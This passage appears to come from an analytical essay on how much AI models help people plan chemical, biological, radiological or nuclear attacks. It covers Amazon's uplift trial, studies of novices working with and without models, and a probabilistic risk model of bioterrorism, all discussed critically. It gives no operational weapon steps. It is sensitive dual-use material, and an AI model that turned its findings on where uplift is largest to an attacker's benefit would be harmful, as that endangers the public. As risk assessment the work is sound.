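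Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The chemical plans did not, even though experts judged that the model's instruction reached expert level in 69% of those written with it, slightly more than in the radiological ones. This suggests that one expert-sounding answer is weak evidence of danger. The share was lowest in biology, at 19%. Amazon concluded that expert-level instruction had become a baseline ability and no longer distinguished one domain from another.

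### Where the reliability bars come from

For its reliability test, Amazon compared the experts' estimates with how often real plots had succeeded. It averaged the technical and operational experts' estimates separately for plans written or revised with the model. The model exceeded the bar if the lower average was above the historical success rate.

| Domain | Bar for delivery, from recorded cases | Experts' estimate for delivery | Bar for mass casualties | Experts' estimate for mass casualties |
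|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% (214 of 387) | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% (23 of 89) | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% (3 of 42) | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 17% (4 of 23) | 8% | none | none |

The nuclear figures refer to stealing and moving material, because that scenario ended before any attack. The radiological plans exceeded both of their thresholds, and the chemical plans exceeded only the threshold for mass casualties.

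The bar is lowest where past plotters failed most often. Only three of 42 radiological plots led to a release, so a radiological plan needs a 7% chance of success to count as reliable, while a chemical plan with a 50% chance would not count. That doesn't fit the usual meaning of "reliably". A historical rate is a reasonable standard for judging whether a model's users would do better than past plotters, but not for deciding how much success is too much. A single bar for all four domains would avoid the problem. Only the radiological plans would exceed a 20% bar, so Amazon's main finding doesn't depend on the unusual bars. At 10%, the chemical plans would exceed it too.

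The bars are also based on few cases. With three successes in 42, the underlying rate could be from about 1.5% to 19.5%, and the radiological estimate of 23% is above that range. For nuclear theft the range is 5% to 39%, so the estimate of 8% might be above or below the true rate. Amazon's nuclear figure also counts only known thefts, which leaves out the most successful thieves, those who were never noticed. No recorded biological or radiological attack had reached 100 casualties, so Amazon based its mass-casualty bars for those attacks on smaller ones.

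The other bars come from a database of plots by non-state groups and individuals, which *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced to researchers. Ackerman also co-wrote the Amazon study. The database covers ideologically motivated incidents and draws on open sources, according to the project page *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Amazon left out the vaguest plots. A larger successor database suggests that the bars don't depend much on which edition is used. Based on the totals in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), attacks and attempted attacks make up about 52% of the successor's chemical events and 21% of its biological ones, though these counts include failed attempts.

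Real plots differ from Amazon's scenarios in more important ways. Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios featured a lone attacker with little money. In the successor database, formal groups account for 64% of events and individuals for 14%, and at least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. An armed group with territory and funds can do things that one person can't. Binder also thinks many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered a CBRN attack and dropped the idea without anyone finding out. If so, the recorded success rates are too high.

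Experts put the chance of delivering a chemical attack and the chance of causing mass casualties both at 11%, which implies that almost every delivered attack would cause at least 100 casualties. About 5% of recorded chemical attacks did. Many real attackers had smaller aims, whereas every participant in this part of the study was told to plan for mass casualties, and this may explain some of the gap. The experts may also have overestimated the harm. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

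Amazon's use of the lower of the two expert averages also affected the result. Technical experts gave the biological plans a 7% chance of delivery, while operational experts gave them 25%, just under the bar of 26%. For mass casualties, the operational estimate was 19.6%, far above the bar of 4%. Using the lower average makes sense if the technical experts better understood why the science would fail, but both panels judged the same plans, so a gap that large means at least one panel was badly wrong.

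An average also doesn't show whether success varies between users or between attempts. A 23% average could mean that every plan had a 23% chance of working, or that 23 in 100 plans were certain to work and the rest were useless. Amazon defines reliability as success "across users with a given frequency", so the distribution matters as much as the average.

The test has no control group either. Amazon published no comparable estimates for plans written without the model, and unaided radiological plans might also have exceeded 7%. The evidence that the model helped comes from the separate uplift comparison.

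A footnote to the main results table gives the reliability threshold as 70%, which contradicts the appendix. This is probably a misprint, because the marks in the table agree with the appendix and 70% is the threshold for a different criterion. But no domain would have met a 70% threshold, so a reader who relied on the footnote would reach the wrong conclusion.

Amazon tested its own model, although specialists from an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, co-wrote the report. After the radiological result, Amazon added training to address the problem and updated its content moderation system. It reports that the model then stayed below the thresholds in new tests, but it gives no figures for them.

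Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates are untested predictions. The participants also couldn't lose their nerve or choose another method, as real plotters sometimes do. In Binder's data, plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, and in 12 of those cases they went on to plan a conventional attack.

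## What accurate information cannot supply

Even with a perfect plan, someone has to do the work. A mirror maker with flawless instructions also needs practice, glass, somewhere to coat it and several free weeks. A person doing something illegal also has to keep the work secret.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. An experienced mirror maker can feel when the polishing tool is about to stick to the glass. A beginner who reads "stop before the tool sticks" still doesn't know what that feels like.

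*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia author, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to two twentieth-century thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek used it to explain how buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they often can't fully express. Michael Polanyi argued that scientists rely on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in an important but qualified sense. A country that later wanted one would partly have to reinvent it.

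They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections. In their account in The Independent, they describe how the physicist Edward Teller was advised not to join the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

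That history shows how badly brilliant theorists can misjudge practical work. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, since much of what those thousands of people did may have been ordinary engineering that they could have written down. The Nth Country Experiment fits the idea of reinvention better, because its physicists needed about three years to produce a design from public literature. Tacit knowledge is also just one of many obstacles to a nuclear programme. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, lists requirements including scarce materials, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money and institutions able to run a large construction project.

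How much a chatbot could help depends on what "tacit" means. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down and knowledge that nobody could. A chatbot might well supply the first kind, such as what a healthy polishing stroke sounds like, once enough hobbyists have described it, but learning the feel of the tool would still take practice.

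### Can a chatbot coach a beginner?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break this knowledge down into separate capabilities and argue that a model could put guidance for each into words.

Brent and McKelvey first cite as evidence a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb despite having no real scientific training. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he relied heavily on online sources, chose between alternatives as circumstances required and repeatedly dealt with unexpected problems. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques researchers use with animal viruses.

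The case refutes the claim that nobody can learn demanding practical work without a teacher. It is weak evidence of how often people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose someone who did. It also complicates the argument that AI is dangerous, because the man had no chatbot, which shows that a persistent person with the internet may not need one. If others like him exist, a model might save them months of work, but they would have some chance of succeeding without it.

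Brent and McKelvey also held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology task, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But accurate guidance in a conversation does not show that a novice could complete the task, which is the point in dispute.

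A chatbot could still plausibly help as a coach. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, expects language models to help users troubleshoot their work and to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. People acquire tacit skill through practice and correction, so a coach can speed up learning without putting the skill into words. If a beginner describes streaks on the glass and the chatbot names the likely cause, the beginner may need three attempts instead of ten.

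This only works if the beginner notices the right thing and the chatbot is right about the equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, describes early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to a text-based reasoning model, but users then complained that its answers were so detailed that they slowed the work.

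### Novices at a computer

Two larger studies from 2026 had very different results. In one, novices answered questions and did programming tasks on a computer, while in the other they worked in a laboratory.

| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 novices from non-scientific fields, 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
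| Time | up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Comparison group | internet without AI | internet without AI |
| Main result | accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core sequence |

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reported the computer study in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The ten non-scientists answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants could program, and each usually did one long task, either with or without models. Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets of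 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of 3.4, so "about four times as accurate" slightly overstates a large improvement. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.9. Novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

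On three of the four sets of questions with expert scores, novices with models outperformed experts. On a virology test, for example, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. This doesn't mean the novices had become experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novice scores in these comparisons come from the group of ten. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used them better than most people would.

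The models often did better alone than with a novice. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the person alone, the model alone and the two together, and they define a second ratio for the purpose:

S = (performance of person with model) ÷ (performance of the better of the two alone)

A value of S below 1 means that the person and the model together did worse than the better of the two did alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%, so S was about 0.5.

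The main exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, some participants found questions from this exam posted online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for it early to limit the problem, but the result is still weak evidence that novices and models do better together than models do alone.

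Models gave no measurable advantage on a long virology problem for which both groups received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper meant participants had to read it but no longer had to search for it. If so, much of the models' value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. The result is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

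### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, report the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together model a workflow in virology. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so participants had to work out the method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

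The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to models, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to have only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five people without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to models could therefore have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

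Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore doesn't show that models are no help.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase. The trial's interval excludes an increase that large, at least for novices using models from mid-2025, but it doesn't exclude a doubling.

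After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability that access helps at all at 85.5%. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, they estimated a ratio of only 1.32. This is lower than the 2.9 you would get by multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks, because the tasks weren't independent. The same people tended to do well or badly across tasks, and some tasks were open only to those who had finished earlier ones.

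Participants with models did get further than the internet group. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed significance.

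The earlier Los Alamos pilot also pointed towards uplift. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day biology procedure. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to o1 would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. The totals after a second attempt are unreliable because Romero-Severson and colleagues report that one more person in the internet group succeeded, which would make two, but give the total as three.

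### Why the two results differ

The age of the models can't explain much of the gap, because both larger studies mostly used the same generation of models. A small part of the gap comes from comparing an odds ratio with a ratio of success rates. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, the computer study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3 as a ratio of accuracies. The laboratory study's interval for a typical task extends to 2.62, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

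The obvious explanation for the rest is that the laboratory work needed tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

But the results for individual tasks don't fully fit that explanation. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because beginners lack tacit skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. A different task required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend the right materials, and they often got both wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. That failure was at least partly due to a lack of accurate information, which a newer model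 might supply without conveying any tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer such errors.

Arithmetic also counts against blaming everything on clumsy hands. Suppose finishing a step takes a right decision and a steady hand, and the model helps only with the decision:

P(step) = P(right decision) × P(steady hand)

If the model raises a beginner's chance of making the right decision from 20% to 60%, it triples their chance of finishing the step, whether their manual skill is good enough 90% of the time or 10%. Poor manual skill lowers success rates by the same factor with and without the model, which leaves the ratio unchanged. But successes become rarer, so a trial needs more people to detect the difference.

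A smaller ratio in the laboratory therefore suggests that the models improved decisions less there than on the tests. One likely reason is that the internet group had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and physical results to learn from, so they could find out much of what they would have learned from a model. The computer study used difficult questions, many from tests meant to challenge experts, and participants could not check their answers by experiment.

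Novices also struggled to use the models well in both settings. In the laboratory, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. Over the weeks, participants with models came to find them less useful, while those without came to believe that models would have helped them. In the computer study, when novices with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next.

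In *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, a report on a meeting of more than 50 experts, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) advised policymakers not to assume that impressive answers mean real ability, or that today's obstacles will last. The laboratory trial supports the first warning, and the errors over DNA sequences are a good reason to take the second seriously.

### Help compared with what, and for whom

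*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an early exercise in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But nobody had tried the same exercise with only the internet, so the chatbots might have contributed little to the students' success.

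Both 2026 studies included an internet-only group, but that condition is becoming artificial. The researchers had to block or avoid the AI summaries that search engines now show by default. A person who searches the web today already has some help from AI, so these studies measure the effect of having AI at all rather than adding one more model.

Hong and colleagues also stopped both groups from getting help from other people. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. This is a sensible baseline for someone working in secret. It is less suitable for a student in a university department, who could ask the person at the next bench and so would gain less from a chatbot.

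The length of a trial is part of the baseline too. If the cell-growing task had ended a week earlier, the model group's head start would probably have produced a larger measured uplift in success. With another eight weeks, the internet group might have caught up. On the harder tasks, extra time could instead widen the gap, because people who had got further with a model's help might have started to finish.

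Developers disagree about which attackers to worry about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the published safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or technology as an example of that background. The Emirati company G42 refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft also considers experts with doctorates. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker.

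The participants in the laboratory trial roughly match the first three descriptions. The ten non-scientists in the computer study had studied subjects such as English and philosophy, so they probably wouldn't count as novices under OpenAI's definition.

A model's help may also matter most to someone who already has related skills. An optician who makes spectacle lenses but has never made a telescope mirror would understand a chatbot's suggestion to change the polishing surface, and could tell whether it had worked. A beginner might not understand the suggestion, and a professional mirror maker wouldn't need it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Brent and McKelvey complain that current benchmarks overlook help to both skilled people and non-experts.

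There is little evidence on how much AI helps experienced people, which is a serious gap. Both laboratory studies recruited only beginners. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so there were few experienced people to compare. The computer study found that a novice with AI can outscore an expert without it on some tests, but it gave its experts no models, so it doesn't show how much higher an expert with AI would score.

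Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack. A model could enlarge that group by helping specialists in neighbouring fields, even if it is useless to the general public.

### Materials, time and secrecy

Peppin and colleagues point out that access to information is usually only an early stage of a biological attack. In their 2025 review, they saw no immediate risk from language models, but that judgment is out of date because it came before the 2026 trials and most current models. An attacker still has to complete the later stages, which require equipment, materials and somewhere to work. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, split the workflow into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. The participants who completed the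 core sequence, about 5%, therefore didn't show that they could have set up a laboratory or run the whole project themselves.

Scarce materials limit the danger in a different way from a low uplift ratio:

P(success) = P(getting the materials) × P(success with the materials)

Suppose a person who has the materials has a 5% chance of succeeding, and a model raises that to 20%. If everyone can get the materials, the overall chance rises by 15 percentage points. If only one person in a hundred can, it rises from 0.05% to 0.2%, an increase of 0.15 points. The uplift ratio is 4 in both cases, so scarce materials reduce the absolute increase but not the ratio.

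The usual reason for concentrating on biology is that its materials are harder to control. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling the special materials they need, whereas biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature and require only common laboratory equipment. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers in biology, and an AI model might supply it. Developers' priorities largely follow this pattern. Anthropic's 2026 risk ratings concern chemical and biological weapons, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* found that most developers say more about the people who might use those weapons than about nuclear or radiological attackers.

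Amazon's trial found material uplift only in radiological plans, which seems to count against this approach, but the two can be consistent. Participants had to write plans but didn't have to obtain anything, so a model could improve their plans a great deal even if the lack of materials would still stop nearly everyone from carrying them out. The historical record is compatible with this, since few radiological plots led to a release.

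The argument that controlled materials are the limit is strongest for nuclear weapons, and it doesn't automatically apply to every weapon that involves radiation. Amazon's experts knew that getting resources was part of the plan, and they still gave the radiological plans a better chance of delivery than the chemical or biological ones. A developer that skipped radiological tests because it assumed materials were the limit would not have seen a result like Amazon's. It makes more sense to test the planning help anyway and to estimate the difficulty of getting materials separately for each kind of weapon.

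Time can make up for some missing skill. The laboratory participants had 156 hours at most, and the researchers didn't allow them to study the tasks at home. A determined person could spend a year on the work and read every evening. The extra time would help only if they could keep getting supplies and survive their own mistakes.

They would also have to stay hidden for longer. Neither laboratory study tested the effect of secrecy, because the participants worked openly, under safety rules, with staff nearby. Someone working in secret can't take a course, ask a supplier a revealing question or show a failed sample to a colleague. A chatbot could replace some of that advice, but if it runs on a company's systems, the company can monitor the questions for signs of misuse.

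## From model capability to the probability of an attack

A trial can show how many more people succeed at a task when they have a model, but that isn't an estimate of risk. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of beginners who can make a telescope mirror from 1% to 11%. The number of extra mirrors depends on how many beginners there are, how many have somewhere to work and how many want a telescope. If almost nobody wants one, even an elevenfold increase in the success rate will add only a few mirrors.

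A threat model can supply the missing quantities. Righetti's report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), does this for one kind of biological attack. In his scenario, an individual or a group of up to five people acts without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. They make and release a known virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His estimate excludes larger groups, states and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so the total biological risk would be higher.

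### The six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police.
- R is the share of the remaining people who would make a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month of effort.
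- E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic of the size above.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

This is a threat chain that starts with the number of people in a population. Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a first degree in science or technology, and everyone else. He then asks what would change if AI models crossed two thresholds. The first is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who succeed at making a known virus in a three-month laboratory trial. The second is that graduates using the models in a planning trial write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. Arrows in the table show the values he changes in this scenario.

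| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for all three groups, with or without AI.

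The evidence behind these numbers varies widely. A comes from statistics on education and wealth, and D from the history of natural pandemics. E is a much rougher estimate that combines three probabilities, which Righetti put at about 40%, 50% and 80%. Their product is 16%, but he used 20%.

R is the hardest to estimate because it concerns how many people want to do something that nobody is known to have done. A comparison with past plots involving CBRN weapons gave 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and a comparison with recorded plots to kill US presidents gave about 0.1. The value of 0.03 lies between them. Righetti looked at survey answers to the same question, which ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million, and suspected that some respondents had misread the question.

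### The result, checked by hand

Multiplying the values in the table gives the number of people who could carry out an attack and the expected number of attempts per year.

| | Capable people, baseline | Attempts per year, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Attempts per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 19,500 | 0.0059 | 39,000 | 0.0117 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
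| Everyone else | 52,000 | 0.0005 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 123,500 | 0.0079 | 1,131,000 | 0.0564 |

One attempt is expected every 126 years without AI help and every 18 years with it. A fifth of attempts start an epidemic, so AI help raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.13%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from about 4,000 to 28,000 a year.

Righetti used ranges instead of single values and ran 100,000 random simulations. He published the medians with 90% ranges and compared them with the median estimates of the reviewers, who were six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting events).

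| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly probability, with AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The hand calculation closely matches his probabilities but gives twice as many deaths, probably because 2.5 million is an average, pulled up by a small chance of a very large epidemic. His range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and the middle of such a skewed range is about 1 million. Using 1 million gives 1,600 and 11,300 deaths, close to the published medians.

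The published figures are medians, but "expected deaths" normally means the average. If the simulated results follow the lognormal curve that Righetti often assumes, his 90% ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard should use the averages.

The results tables label the parameter O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the text defines it as the share who succeed, and the totals match the text's definition. Taken literally, the label would give about 307,000 capable people at baseline, more than three times the published 89,000. The text also mentions a value of 50% for the less trained groups, where the tables use 26%. Using 50% would hardly change the baseline, but it would raise the probability with AI to about 2%.

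The summary page for GovAI's report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the headline rise from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, but the full report gives those figures as the reviewers' medians.

All these estimates assume no extra safeguards, because they are meant to show what such safeguards would be worth. They are also averages over very different years. At an annual probability of 1%, no such epidemic happens in 99 years out of 100, on average, and in the other year hundreds of thousands or millions of people may die.

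### Which assumptions drive the result

At baseline, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts, although they are the smallest of the three groups. They are more likely to succeed, and Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try. With AI help, science graduates account for 61% of attempts and people with doctorates for 21%. A developer that studied only how AI helps experts would miss most of the increase.

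Making the changes one at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success rises among science graduates | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success rises in the other two groups | 0.68% |
| More people try because success is likelier | 1.13% |

The trial in the scenario would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement about effects the trial would not test. One reviewer considered raising the share of people who try but decided this was too speculative. Without that change, the hand calculation gives 0.68%, near the reviewers' median of 0.6%.

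O stays the same even though this scenario is partly defined by the model's help with operational planning. Two effects roughly cancel. At baseline, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually able and determined, so they would also do fairly well at the practical side. When a model helps many more people complete the laboratory work, those who succeed are less capable on average, and the model's planning help makes up the difference. This is a reasonable guess, but neither effect has been measured. One reviewer objected that a person who handles the science well may be terrible at staying hidden.

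The step from the trial to L is also questionable. L is meant to account for people giving up, and Righetti estimates that only 32% of those who work for a month would continue for three. But he adds to L the full 10 points from a three-month trial, whose participants would have a financial reason to stay. If only the people who lasted three months gained 10 points, L would rise to about 4%, and the yearly probability with AI would be 0.70% instead of 1.13%. A good coach might also keep people going longer, which would raise the figure again.

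Because the threshold is in percentage points, how hard it is to reach depends on the baseline. A rise of ten points from 1% is an elevenfold uplift. The same rise from the internet group's 6.6% in the 2025 laboratory trial of novices would be only about a 2.5-fold uplift, which that trial couldn't quite rule out. But the trial's tasks were simpler than those in the scenario, so its 6.6% can't simply replace the 1%.

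In Righetti's simulations, the effect of changing one parameter depends heavily on the others. Raising only laboratory success among science graduates, to 10%, left the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the share who try to attack, to one per million, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. A large effect in an uplift trial can therefore add little risk while few people try to attack, but the same effect would be much more dangerous if more people did.

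In a second scenario, models also help find new pathogens. The yearly probability rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but the median number of expected deaths reaches 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### What forecasters expect

The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support for his estimates than it seems. They read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, and they could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. He chose the reviewers by convenience, though he tried to include people with different views. They also disagreed more than their similar medians suggest, since some individual ranges didn't overlap.

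The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), of people who had not seen his estimates. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

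That is a fivefold rise, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's medians and sixfold in his reviewers'. But the questions differ. Righetti's model covers only deliberate attacks by individuals and tiny groups, while the survey's human-caused epidemics could also come from a laboratory accident. He suggests that this partly explains the survey's higher baseline. The survey's higher death threshold makes little difference, because about 95% of the epidemics in his model would pass 100,000 deaths.

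The two sources are also not fully independent, because Righetti used answers from the same survey to estimate several parameters, although he gave some of those answers little weight. The comparison is a useful check that his multiplication doesn't produce a result experts would find absurd, but it can't show that either estimate is right, since both rest largely on judgement about an unprecedented event.

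Forecasts of trials are easier to test than forecasts of epidemics because the results arrive within months. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. The superforecasters' accuracy is a reason to take their views on uplift seriously, but skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting how many people will attempt mass murder.

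The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The result is almost the same in Righetti's model, where the yearly probability of an epidemic rises by a factor of 2.05 if laboratory success rises fivefold among people without doctorates and nothing else changes. The factor is smaller than five because most of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates, whose success rate stays the same.

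### Can anyone put a number on a rare attack?

Critics can point out that experience will rarely correct such estimates. If the true yearly probability is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 98.5%. If it is 1%, the chance is 90.4%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely favour the lower estimate. Only after about 270 such years would the record be ten times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, and the technology will have changed completely long before then.

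Unlike storms and machine parts, attackers also react to events. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that news coverage of a new virus could inspire several attempts at once. A yearly rate based on quiet decades would not account for such increases. The public record is also incomplete. Some specialists told him that the true number of people who intend to use one toxin is more than 30 times the number implied by reported incidents in the US.

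Experts have used similar models to reach very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism, so sharing a formula doesn't resolve disagreements about its inputs. Breaking a risk into stages can also bias the estimate downward. People who assign a modest probability to each stage may forget that anyone who has passed the earlier stages is unusually capable. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked them for a separate overall estimate after the stage probabilities were multiplied. Several gave estimates that differed from the model's result, though the medians stayed close to it.

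These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but weaker reasons to avoid estimating at all, because a developer has to decide about safeguards either way. Releasing a model without safeguards only makes sense if the added risk is small compared with the burden of preventing it, so anyone making that decision relies on a probability, even if they don't state it. Writing the estimate down lets other people see which assumption they reject. A reader who thinks far fewer people would attempt an attack can change R and keep the other values.

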